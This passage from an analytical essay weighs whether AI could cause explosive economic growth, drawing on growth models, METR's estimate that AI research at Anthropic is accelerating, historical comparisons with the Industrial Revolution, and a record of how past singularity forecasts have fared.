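| A² | Hyperbolically | Yes |

Ord thinks the middle case could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with log(A) because they learn a little from one another, the rule is A·log(A). Kurzweil preferred the same formula in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

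Even so, only a narrow set of formulas produces growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time. That set widens once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes. AI systems improve in rounds rather than continuously, because a person or program must design each successor, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

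He shows that capability reaches infinity by a definite date only if the times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every finite level. If the nth round takes 1/n years, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, which shrinks slightly faster, capability reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it. Speeding up the rounds therefore matters far more than making each one more productive.

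Yudkowsky's example from the 1990s, in which computers keep halving the time they need to double their own speed, meets both conditions. Ord traces this argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The argument works because the generation time halves every round, but real generation times probably can't keep shrinking. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

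Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. At first, progress is exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, each round of research gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher but finite rate, until capability nears some limit and levels off. If machines completed each round ten times as fast as humans, a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year.

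This would also closely resemble Hanson's picture of a jump between growth modes, in which growth accelerates only during the shift from one steady rate to another.

The phases would be hard to identify while they were happening. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose using records of power, data and test scores to track how steeply improvement rises with capability, and so to check whether a runaway is possible. Ord's results limit what such a test can show, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course. A curve that is steep for a while and then shallow may never get there. Monthly growth rates of 10, then 20, then 30 percent would be alarming, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Ord suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times.

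### From land to labour

Machines that replaced workers would remove a limit on growth, as steam power and coal did with land in the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from substitution* uses the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues to argue that escaping the limit set by land could by itself have produced the rise in British growth. From 1750, population, wages and the stock of equipment all grew quickly. If the economy had needed land as much as before, land rents would have soared, but they stayed almost flat.

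Labour is now the input that is hard to increase. If workers receive 60 percent of income and the owners of machines and buildings receive 40 percent, standard models imply that doubling the machines and buildings raises output by only about a third. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Labour's share of income is therefore a useful indicator, and so far it has not fallen much in the 2020s.

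For machines to restart the acceleration, the essay argues, AI services would have to become a large majority of the economy, and their whole supply chain would have to need very few workers. A program that replaces a hundred office workers does not free the economy from labour if it takes a hundred builders, technicians and chip engineers to keep it running. Many people track the growth of AI, but the essay could point to no serious attempt to estimate how much labour the supply chain uses.

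There are also reasons to doubt the parallel. Labour has much more varied uses than farmland, so it should be harder to replace. The essay calls British growth after 1800 explosive, but that growth stayed far below 30 percent a year. Once land mattered less, the economy ran into other limits, including the supply of workers and ideas. An economy that no longer needed workers might similarly run short of energy or minerals.

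### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give the economists' case against expecting explosive growth soon. They think growth above 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They are nonetheless "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in its abilities is already happening. They also accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out explosive growth, because even a textbook model produces it once machines can replace labour.

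They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. This helps show how large a change a double-digit forecast implies, though a surprising total may still be possible. Income per person in China grew 20-fold between 1975 and 2020, but that took 45 years and relied heavily on methods that other countries had already developed.

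Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines have automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology itself grows explosively.

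The first assumption is doubtful because new methods spread slowly. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that the most productive firms are pulling further ahead of the rest. If ideas stay inside the leading firms, producing more ideas does little for the economy as a whole.

The second assumption matters because people may want more of whatever machines can't provide. Suppose half of all workers make things that machines could make, the other half provide care and other services that people want from a human, and buyers want the two in fixed proportions. If machines take over all the work of the first group, those workers can move into human services and double their output. The whole economy then doubles, but it can't grow any further until human services do, however good the machines become. If this doubling takes 15 years, growth averages 4.7 percent a year.

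The fifth assumption may not be strictly necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth, one of which is that automating many tasks in a short time would raise output enormously. An economy could grow very fast for a few years in this way without any explosion in technology.

### What the other side replies

Researchers who expect explosive growth often include bottlenecks in their models. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes one such model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The group was surprised that growth in the model could exceed 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year required AI to automate roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

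Much of the dispute is about how quickly companies will automate. In an economy with fixed proportions like the one above, automating 30 percent of the work lets the whole workforce do the remaining 70 percent, so output rises by at most 43 percent. That increase works out to about 2.4 percent a year if the automation takes 15 years, and almost 20 percent a year if it takes two. Epoch AI's model has many more parts than this calculation.

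The calculation also shows the difference between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that speeds up growth only while people are adopting it. Once everyone has one, output is permanently higher, but growth returns to its old rate. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects lasted longer because they led to further inventions and discoveries. AI would need to be more like these to change the growth rate permanently.

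Supporters also appeal to history. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu argues that acceleration on this scale is something of a historical norm, because growth rose greatly after both the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolutions. He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. Clancy warns that simplifications that are harmless in familiar conditions may matter when a model is applied far outside them.

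How good the precedent is depends on how one measures the jump. In Mokyr's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised growth about tenfold, from 0.15 or 0.20 percent to 1.5 percent or more. Going from 3 percent to 30 percent would also be a tenfold rise, but it would add 27 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 the first time. Ratios are the natural measure if growth feeds on itself, as Davidson thinks. They are less informative if each extra point of growth requires people to build, install and learn to use a certain amount of new equipment every year. Catch-up growth shows that an economy can expand by 10 percent a year without collapsing, at least when it can buy proven technology from abroad.

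Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) says the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they may differ less about AI than about their prior beliefs. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

### Will people buy enough computing?

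The Australian economist John Quiggin made a similar observation in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He could download shelves of books within minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. People whose lives centred on computers saw very rapid progress, while transport had hardly improved.

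Quiggin (2026) republished the review in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction about the demand for computing. As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the effect on its share of the economy depends on how much more, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the quantity, and total spending stays the same. Halving the price raises spending by 41 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and lowers it by 29 percent if the elasticity is 0.5.

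Quiggin says that for decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. An elasticity clearly above 1 would let AI take up an ever larger share, as an explosion requires. He thinks this could happen if superintelligent agents are developed. The other possibility he describes is that AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves many others largely unchanged. Society would still benefit greatly, but most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. In late November 2026 he found the second outcome a little more plausible, though he thought nobody could be sure.

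The past elasticity may not predict future demand, because the product is changing. For decades, cheaper computing meant more of what computers already did. If a company can buy something that does an accountant's whole job, its demand for that product will depend on what accountants cost. But this reply assumes that AI can do whole jobs, which is part of the dispute.

### AI research is speeding up

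The best evidence that a loop of this kind has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR released two reports on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic had given it about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. One estimated how much AI development at the company had accelerated. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its AI was yet speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and that it had invited METR to look into that claim.

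METR measured progress with an index that combines the results of many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

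METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase its computing power faster. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not have sustained it. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Without AI's help, the pace would then have been about 1.2 times the earlier one, instead of 1.9 times.

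Most of this help still came from people using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI systems working on their own would soon contribute more. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls. Jones's equation is another reason to doubt them. If research labour had really risen 12-fold and λ were 3/4, progress would have been about six times as fast. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or a shortage of something other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, was slowing the research.

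There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

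Test scores may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real tasks were messier than test tasks, and the ones AI could complete were much shorter than forecast. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than forecast.

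Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. A single doubling of the pace would fit Ord's phase of rising growth rates, but it would also fit a one-time gain from a better tool. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

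### Why the economy has not sped up

So far, AI has affected the economy mainly through spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates, using the US Federal Reserve's economic model, that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The investment is enormous, but most of it goes on imports, which do not count towards American output. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. These are increases in the level of GDP, and Furman expects them to reverse if the boom ends. He believes AI is also beginning to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

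A better AI model raises economic output only after companies buy it, find out what it can do and reorganise work around it, and some tasks will still need people. Anthropic's research can therefore double in speed while its customers change at their usual pace.

A sector's effect on overall growth also depends on its size. If AI services made up half a percent of the economy and their output doubled in a year, they would add only half a percentage point to growth. If they kept doubling every year, they would add about 7.4 percentage points in the fifth year, provided people kept buying and the rest of the economy stayed the same size.

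To sustain such growth, the economy would have to repeat a much longer loop than the one METR studied. AI companies would have to earn revenue, spend it on data centres, chip factories and power stations, wait for these to be built, and then sell the additional output. In Ord's terms, this loop has a generation time of years. Faster AI research shortens one part of it, but *Explosive growth from substitution* predicts that the effect on growth will be gradual because AI needs physical equipment.

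## What does each view imply for forecasting?

AI research has sped up, but economic growth has not. People with very different views of history can accept both facts, because they disagree mainly about what comes next. The table compares five positions. The past-singularity view and the one-time transition view lead to similar forecasts, but the first is about how people live and work, while the second is only about growth rates.

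| Position | Basis for the forecast | Forecast for 2050 | Do forecasts fail past some point? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine singularity | Machines' growing ability, especially at designing better machines | Superhuman minds and very fast progress, if Vinge or Kurzweil has the date right | Yes, or at least they become much less reliable once superhuman minds drive progress | Machines do AI research better than people for many years, but progress does not keep speeding up |
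| Past-singularity view | The way of life that took shape in the long nineteenth century | Richer versions of today's leading societies, with more countries catching up | No, because the break is behind us | New technology changes daily life and institutions as much as industrialisation did |
| Continuing hyperbolic growth | The tendency of growth to rise with the size of the world economy | World growth above the record of about 5 percent a year, and still rising | Yes, at some time before the formula reaches infinity | World output doubles several more times without growing any faster |
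| Growth modes | Steady growth within each mode, and the size of earlier jumps | Growth of about 3 percent a year, or a new mode in which output doubles in anything from years to weeks | Only at a jump, which nobody can date in advance | Growth drifts for a century without settling at a steady rate |
| One-time transition | The steady growth of frontier economies since about 1900 | Frontier growth per person of about 2 percent a year, or less | No | Frontier growth rises to a much higher rate and stays there |

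Most of these tests are slow. If machines take over AI research, people could check within a few years whether it keeps speeding up, but testing the growth theories takes decades of data. The growth-modes view is the hardest to refute because it is compatible with a long wait for faster growth. AI Impacts points out that someone who holds this view should expect slower growth while the current mode lasts than someone who believes in a single accelerating curve would, but may also expect a much faster mode at some point.

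Even hyperbolic growth could look ordinary until mid-century. If the world economy had followed a smooth curve with Roodman's B of 0.55 and his median date of 2047 for infinity, it would have grown by about 6.5 percent in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. If the curve instead restarts from growth of 3.3 percent in 2026, it reaches infinity in about 2081, and growth in 2050 is a little under 6 percent, which would narrowly set a record.

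### What the growth rates add up to

Growth compounds, so annual rates that sound similar can lead to very different outcomes over decades. The next table shows how much a frontier economy and an income of $50,000 would each grow from 2026 to 2050 at several rates.

The 2.8 percent figure is Clancy's (2026) estimate, in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, of what an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution would mean now. The 4.5 percent figure is the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Anthropic's economists have described scenarios with annual growth of 2.4 percent ("modest"), 5.4 percent ("substantial") and 15.4 percent ("extreme").

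| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Size in 2050 (2026 = 1) | $50,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Steady frontier growth | 1.6 | $80,000 |
| 2.8% | Clancy's equivalent of the Industrial Revolution | 1.9 | $97,000 |
| 4.5% | Moll and Imas's baseline | 2.9 | $144,000 |
| 15.4% | Anthropic's extreme scenario | 31 | $1.6 million |
| 30% | The threshold for explosive growth | About 540 | $27 million |

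The extreme scenario also has unemployment of 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers. The figures Jack Clark quoted for an extreme scenario imply average growth of a little over 9 percent a year up to 2030, so 15.4 percent may be a rate that growth reaches rather than an average. Even 15.4 percent is about half the threshold for explosive growth.

The timing of faster growth matters as much as its rate. If a frontier economy grew by 2 percent a year until 2045 and by 30 percent a year after that, it would be 5.4 times its present size in 2050, compared with 540 times if the 30 percent growth began now. Forecasters who all expect explosive growth can therefore differ a hundredfold in their estimates for 2050.

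Averages are also misleading here. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95 percent chance to growth of 2 percent a year until 2050 and a 5 percent chance to growth of 30 percent. The most likely result is an economy 1.6 times as large, but the probability-weighted average is about 29 times as large, far from either result. Forecasters who agree about what will probably happen can still have very different averages if they disagree about a small chance of explosive growth.

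### Outside and inside views

Someone who wants to know how long a kitchen renovation will take can list the steps and add up the time for each. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case. Or they can ask how long their neighbours' renovations took. This is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. People often prefer the outside view because a list of steps leaves out unforeseen delays.

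For kitchens, it is fairly clear which cases are similar. For the future of growth it isn't, and the choice of cases largely determines the answer:

- Frontier economies since 1900 suggest about 2 percent a year.
- The world economy since the start of farming, as Roodman modelled it, suggests an explosion this century.
- The switches from hunting to farming and from farming to industry suggest that another jump is possible, and Hanson's model makes it an enormous one.
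- Earlier useful technologies suggest something much smaller. The Bennett School of Public Policy piece gives the example of broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.
- Earlier forecasts of thinking machines suggest that such forecasts tend to come too early.

All of these are outside views, so forecasters told to "take the outside view" still need a reason to prefer one set of cases. The frontier record has the best data and the economies most like today's, but it includes no machine that could do a researcher's whole job. The long record includes great changes in growth, but its early figures are close to guesswork. Hanson's method has only two earlier transitions between human economies to draw on. Whether AI belongs in the same class as broadband depends on whether it can replace workers or only help them, which is the question the forecast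 was meant to answer.

Choosing cases therefore requires some theory of what causes growth, which is an inside view. Davidson's loop, in which AI systems help to produce more AI systems, is a reason to expect more from AI than from broadband. Moll and Imas's bottlenecks are a reason to doubt that a faster loop in the laboratory will soon speed up everything else. The Bennett School piece adds that most economic studies of AI are about how much more people could produce, and few are about what the extra production would be for.

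The frontier record is the best starting point for forecasting the next few years, because it has held through electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers. It deserves less weight in longer-range forecasts, and less still if AI starts to replace workers across whole supply chains.

### Clancy's test of the Industrial Revolution

People who expect explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution in reply to skeptics. They argue that someone in 1700 would have wrongly dismissed modern growth rates as absurd, so people today should not dismiss a tenfold acceleration just because it sounds absurd. The economist Matt Clancy, who debated Tamay Besiroglu in *Asterisk*, thinks this argument is overstated.

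Clancy starts with figures that seem to support the idea that growth could rise from 3 percent a year to 30. British output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then accelerated to about 1.02 percent a year by 1850, roughly a 15-fold increase, and stayed there until 1913. If growth could rise that much once, a tenfold rise doesn't look so strange.

But a growth multiple is not very informative when the starting rate is close to zero. Broadberry and colleagues found that English output per person grew by 0.20 percent a year over the four centuries before 1700. From that starting rate, the same later growth would be only a fivefold acceleration. The increase measured in percentage points would hardly change, falling from 0.95 to 0.82.

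Clancy compares the acceleration with the ordinary fluctuations in growth at the time. When the Industrial Revolution began, years with ten times the long-run average growth were fairly common. The average was 0.07 percent, so ten times that was only 0.7 percent, which a farming economy could easily exceed when a good harvest followed a bad one. Such growth is much rarer today. The world economy would have to grow by 30 percent or more in a year, and its fastest growth on record, in the 1950s and 1960s, was about 5 percent.

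Clancy then expresses the acceleration in standard deviations, which measure how far growth in a typical year is from its average. As a hypothetical example, if growth in the old economy typically differed from its average by 4 percentage points, a lasting rise of 1 point would be a quarter of a standard deviation. If growth in a modern economy typically differs from its average by 2 points, a quarter of a standard deviation would be half a point. Using the historical figures, Clancy finds that an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution would bring growth in today's frontier economies to around 2.8 percent a year.

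The best reply is that growth of 1 percent a year was not sustained before industrialisation. A single year of such growth was nothing special in 1650, but a bad harvest soon cancelled the gains from a good one. Over a century, income rises by only 7 percent if it grows at 0.07 percent a year, but reaches 2.8 times its starting level at 1.02 percent.

Weather, war and disease also caused many of the early swings, and they have little to do with what later made growth last. If harvests had been twice as erratic, Clancy's measure would make the Industrial Revolution half as large, even with the same steam engines and factories. The measure is better at capturing how surprising one year's figure would have been than how much had changed.

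Clancy's end date of 1850 matters less, although frontier growth kept rising afterward. Using the long-run US rate of 1.7 percent as the final rate makes the rise about 1.7 times as large. If frontier growth is now 2 percent, the modern equivalent becomes about 3.4 percent instead of 2.8 percent, still far below 30 percent.

Clancy's test therefore rebuts the argument it was aimed at. Incredulity about 30 percent growth is better justified than incredulity about 1 percent growth would have been in 1700, because nobody has seen a large frontier economy grow by 30 percent even in a single year. But the test provides little evidence about whether machines could cause such growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* avoids this problem by examining how far the mechanism behind the earlier acceleration operates today, which doesn't depend on the choice between multiples and standard deviations.

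### Karnofsky's case against business as usual

A forecaster who accepts Clancy's result may conclude that growth of about 2 percent is the default, and that anyone who predicts something else needs extraordinary evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *This Can't Go On* that steady growth is itself extraordinary. He calls the usual attitude "Business As Usual", in which people expect each year to differ slightly from the last and think they can generally take a few extra years to adapt.

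His main argument is that 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent a year would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. That is less time than has passed since farming began. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

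Energy use would reach its limits sooner. Growing at 2.3 percent a year, it would increase tenfold each century and in about 400 years would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Karnofsky cites a calculation that it would match the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Growth must therefore slow to a stop, speed up until it hits the limits, or end in catastrophe. Karnofsky calls these outcomes stagnation, explosion and collapse. An explosion would be brief. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within about 20 years.

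In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reports an objection from some readers that people could keep making life better without using more materials. A new song or a better medicine, for example, can add value without using more atoms. Karnofsky had already accepted that technology might conceivably support a civilisation's worth of value per atom, but thought this would transform life far more than anything in history. This is a good answer because, even if the growth rate could be sustained this way, the result would not be business as usual.

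Other readers asked why a limit thousands of years away should matter now. Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at history as someone billions of years old would, and that from that perspective the present rate of growth has only just started.

For a forecast to 2050, those readers have a point. If the present period of growth were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending within 24 years would be 0.3 percent. A forecaster could instead reason from the period's age, about 200 years. If today is a random moment in the period, the chance of it ending within 24 years is 24 divided by 224, or about 11 percent. Neither figure uses information about AI. The second is more than 30 times the first because it is based on how long growth has lasted so far rather than how long it could last.

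Karnofsky's argument weakens the view that business as usual is a law of nature, but leaves it as the most likely forecast for the next few decades. He uses the argument mainly to reject the idea, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, that forecasts of transformative AI need very strong evidence because they would break a pattern of constant growth. Either a long acceleration or a series of growth modes would undermine that idea, though he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if it relied on modes.

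He also accepts that better historical data might show no long acceleration at all. The theoretical case for an AI explosion would remain, with less historical support. Garfinkel is already close to that position. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he concluded that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might otherwise suppose.

### How the dated forecasts have done

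Four well-known forecasts are specific enough to check.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Wrong |
| Good | 1965 | Probably an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open, with four years left |
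| Kurzweil | 2005 | New machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005 | 2045 | Open |

The formula that von Foerster and colleagues used had fitted nineteen centuries of estimates, which did not help once people's decisions about children changed.

Good's forecast was wrong by at least a quarter of a century. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, but Naam's data on everyday office tasks suggest that AI doesn't yet surpass people at everything, as Good's definition requires. Good did say only that his forecast was more likely than not to come true.

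Vinge gave calendar years partly because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. In his essay's abstract, Vinge predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, so by 2023, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. In the main text, he gives a window of 2005 to 2030. The human era has not ended. It is debatable whether the means existed in 2023, since developers were already training large AI models but did not know how far the method would go.

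The signs Vinge listed mostly favour his view. Progress in computer hardware did not stall in the early 2000s, and machines have moved up from routine work to programming and research mathematics. But he also expected lasting technological unemployment, which has not clearly arrived. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found small and somewhat mixed effects on the US labour market. Vinge also thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, so its absence so far doesn't show that it is far away.

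Vinge's event has not happened under a strict definition, because no system is better than people at intellectual work in general. His prediction would count as correct within the period he predicted if the definition were looser, such as doing important research that no human had managed. His claim that such minds would make progress "much more rapid" is a better test because it depends less on the choice of definition. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is some evidence for that claim, but only within AI research.

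Kurzweil's date is too far in the future to score, but forecasters can already test his assumption that the pace of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, progress in 2026 should be about six times as fast as in 2000, yet growth in output per person in the most advanced economies has not risen. Kurzweil was writing about technology rather than output. He could answer that output figures miss much of what computers do, but they would have to miss nearly all of a sixfold acceleration.

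These four forecasts all became famous, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often such predictions come true. Vinge's looks the best, but it also had the widest range of dates.

### Mathematical results and economic output

By the end of 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Furman, meanwhile, estimated in November that building data centres had raised US output by 0.3 percent, about two months of growth at 2 percent a year.

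The two facts are less contradictory than they look. Furman's figure measures the effect of spending on buildings and equipment and leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, so it would be the same if the models had proved nothing. According to Furman, spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this was 1.3 percent of GDP more than the earlier trend implied. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports.

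Further building would not change the result much. In Furman's simulation, GDP is about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 than without the boom if the extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP. If the spending keeps rising by another half a percent of GDP each year, the gain is about 0.7 percent. Both gains are small next to the forecasts of explosive growth, which depend on what people do with the data centres after building them.

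Proofs do not appear directly in GDP either. A mathematician can publish a proof for free, and any effect on output comes later, if someone uses the result or applies the same AI to other work. Carollo and colleagues report that AI use is growing rapidly but most firms use it lightly or not at all. They find a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and think a recent improvement in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it covers little of what the newest models can do.

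The contrast is evidence against the view that economic growth would follow AI's abilities within a year or two. It is much weaker evidence against Davidson's or Clark's views, because both expect AI to work partly through research and new equipment, which take time. It also fits the outcome Quiggin thought slightly more plausible, in which AI transforms mathematics and coding but leaves much of the economy unchanged. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence from ordinary firms on whether AI can do whole jobs or only help with them.

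### What economists said in July 2026

Some of the economists who study these figures now take seriously the possibility of a much larger change. On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) introduces it, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) includes the full text. According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, with large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the opportunities. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building the incentives and institutions to steer AI toward complementing people.

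More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when it came out, and the number was soon close to 2,000. The signers included Paul Krugman, Daron Acemoglu and Tyler Cowen, who is known for arguing that growth has slowed since the 1970s. Furman also signed, which is consistent with his November estimate because he was measuring what AI had done so far, while the statement is about what it could do.

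The statement is weak as a forecast because it gives no growth rate or probability, and almost any outcome is consistent with a claim that something "may" happen. Axios suggests that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text brief and vague. The statement is better evidence of which possibilities leading economists think are worth preparing for than of which they expect.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the signatories were asking policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and he thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. When the statement came out, Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, had argued that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late, because steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may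 allow only a few years.

Their disagreement depends partly on the growth rates that the five positions imply. At 2.8 percent a year, an economy takes about 25 years to double, and governments can correct many mistakes as they go. At 30 percent, it doubles in under three years, which is less than a normal parliamentary term in many countries. Cochrane's worry about bad policy applies at both rates, but waiting would do much more harm at 30 percent.

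### Stanford's indicators

A forecaster who does not want to rely on predictions can watch for early signs of explosive growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures of the US economy that should change if AI is starting to cause such growth. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an economic singularity and concluded that it was not near. The tracker uses three of his tests and adds others.

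For each measure, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate how the measure would have behaved if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level, and compare the latest figures with the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

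| Result on 1 July 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labour productivity; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
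| Contradictory | None |

The researchers saw no decisive evidence of transformation. If the measures had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 of the 12 would be expected to reach the 80th percentile by chance, and 6 did. But the measures are related to one another, so those 6 results are not independent evidence.

Both measures rated "strong evidence" were already rising before the recent advances in AI and have continued on the same trend. Because the simulations hold each measure near its 2010 level, a steady rise over many years is enough for that rating. The researchers chose this deliberately, since they regard a lasting trend towards capital and software as evidence in itself. Such a trend is reasonable evidence for a long shift away from labour, but not for a recent change of pace.

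Real interest rates are useful for forecasting because they reflect the expectations of people with money at stake. Anyone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Rates are high, but not clearly outside their historical range. Furman attributes part of this to the AI boom adding spending to an economy already near full employment, which pushes rates up whether or not anyone expects explosive growth.

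The supply-chain measures are the most direct evidence on whether machines could restart the acceleration. They trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers and add up how much goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If capital's share for electronics reached 100 percent, machines could in effect produce more machines without human labour. This measure is close to the estimate that *Explosive growth from substitution* could not find. In July 2026, capital's share for electronics was flat or falling slightly.
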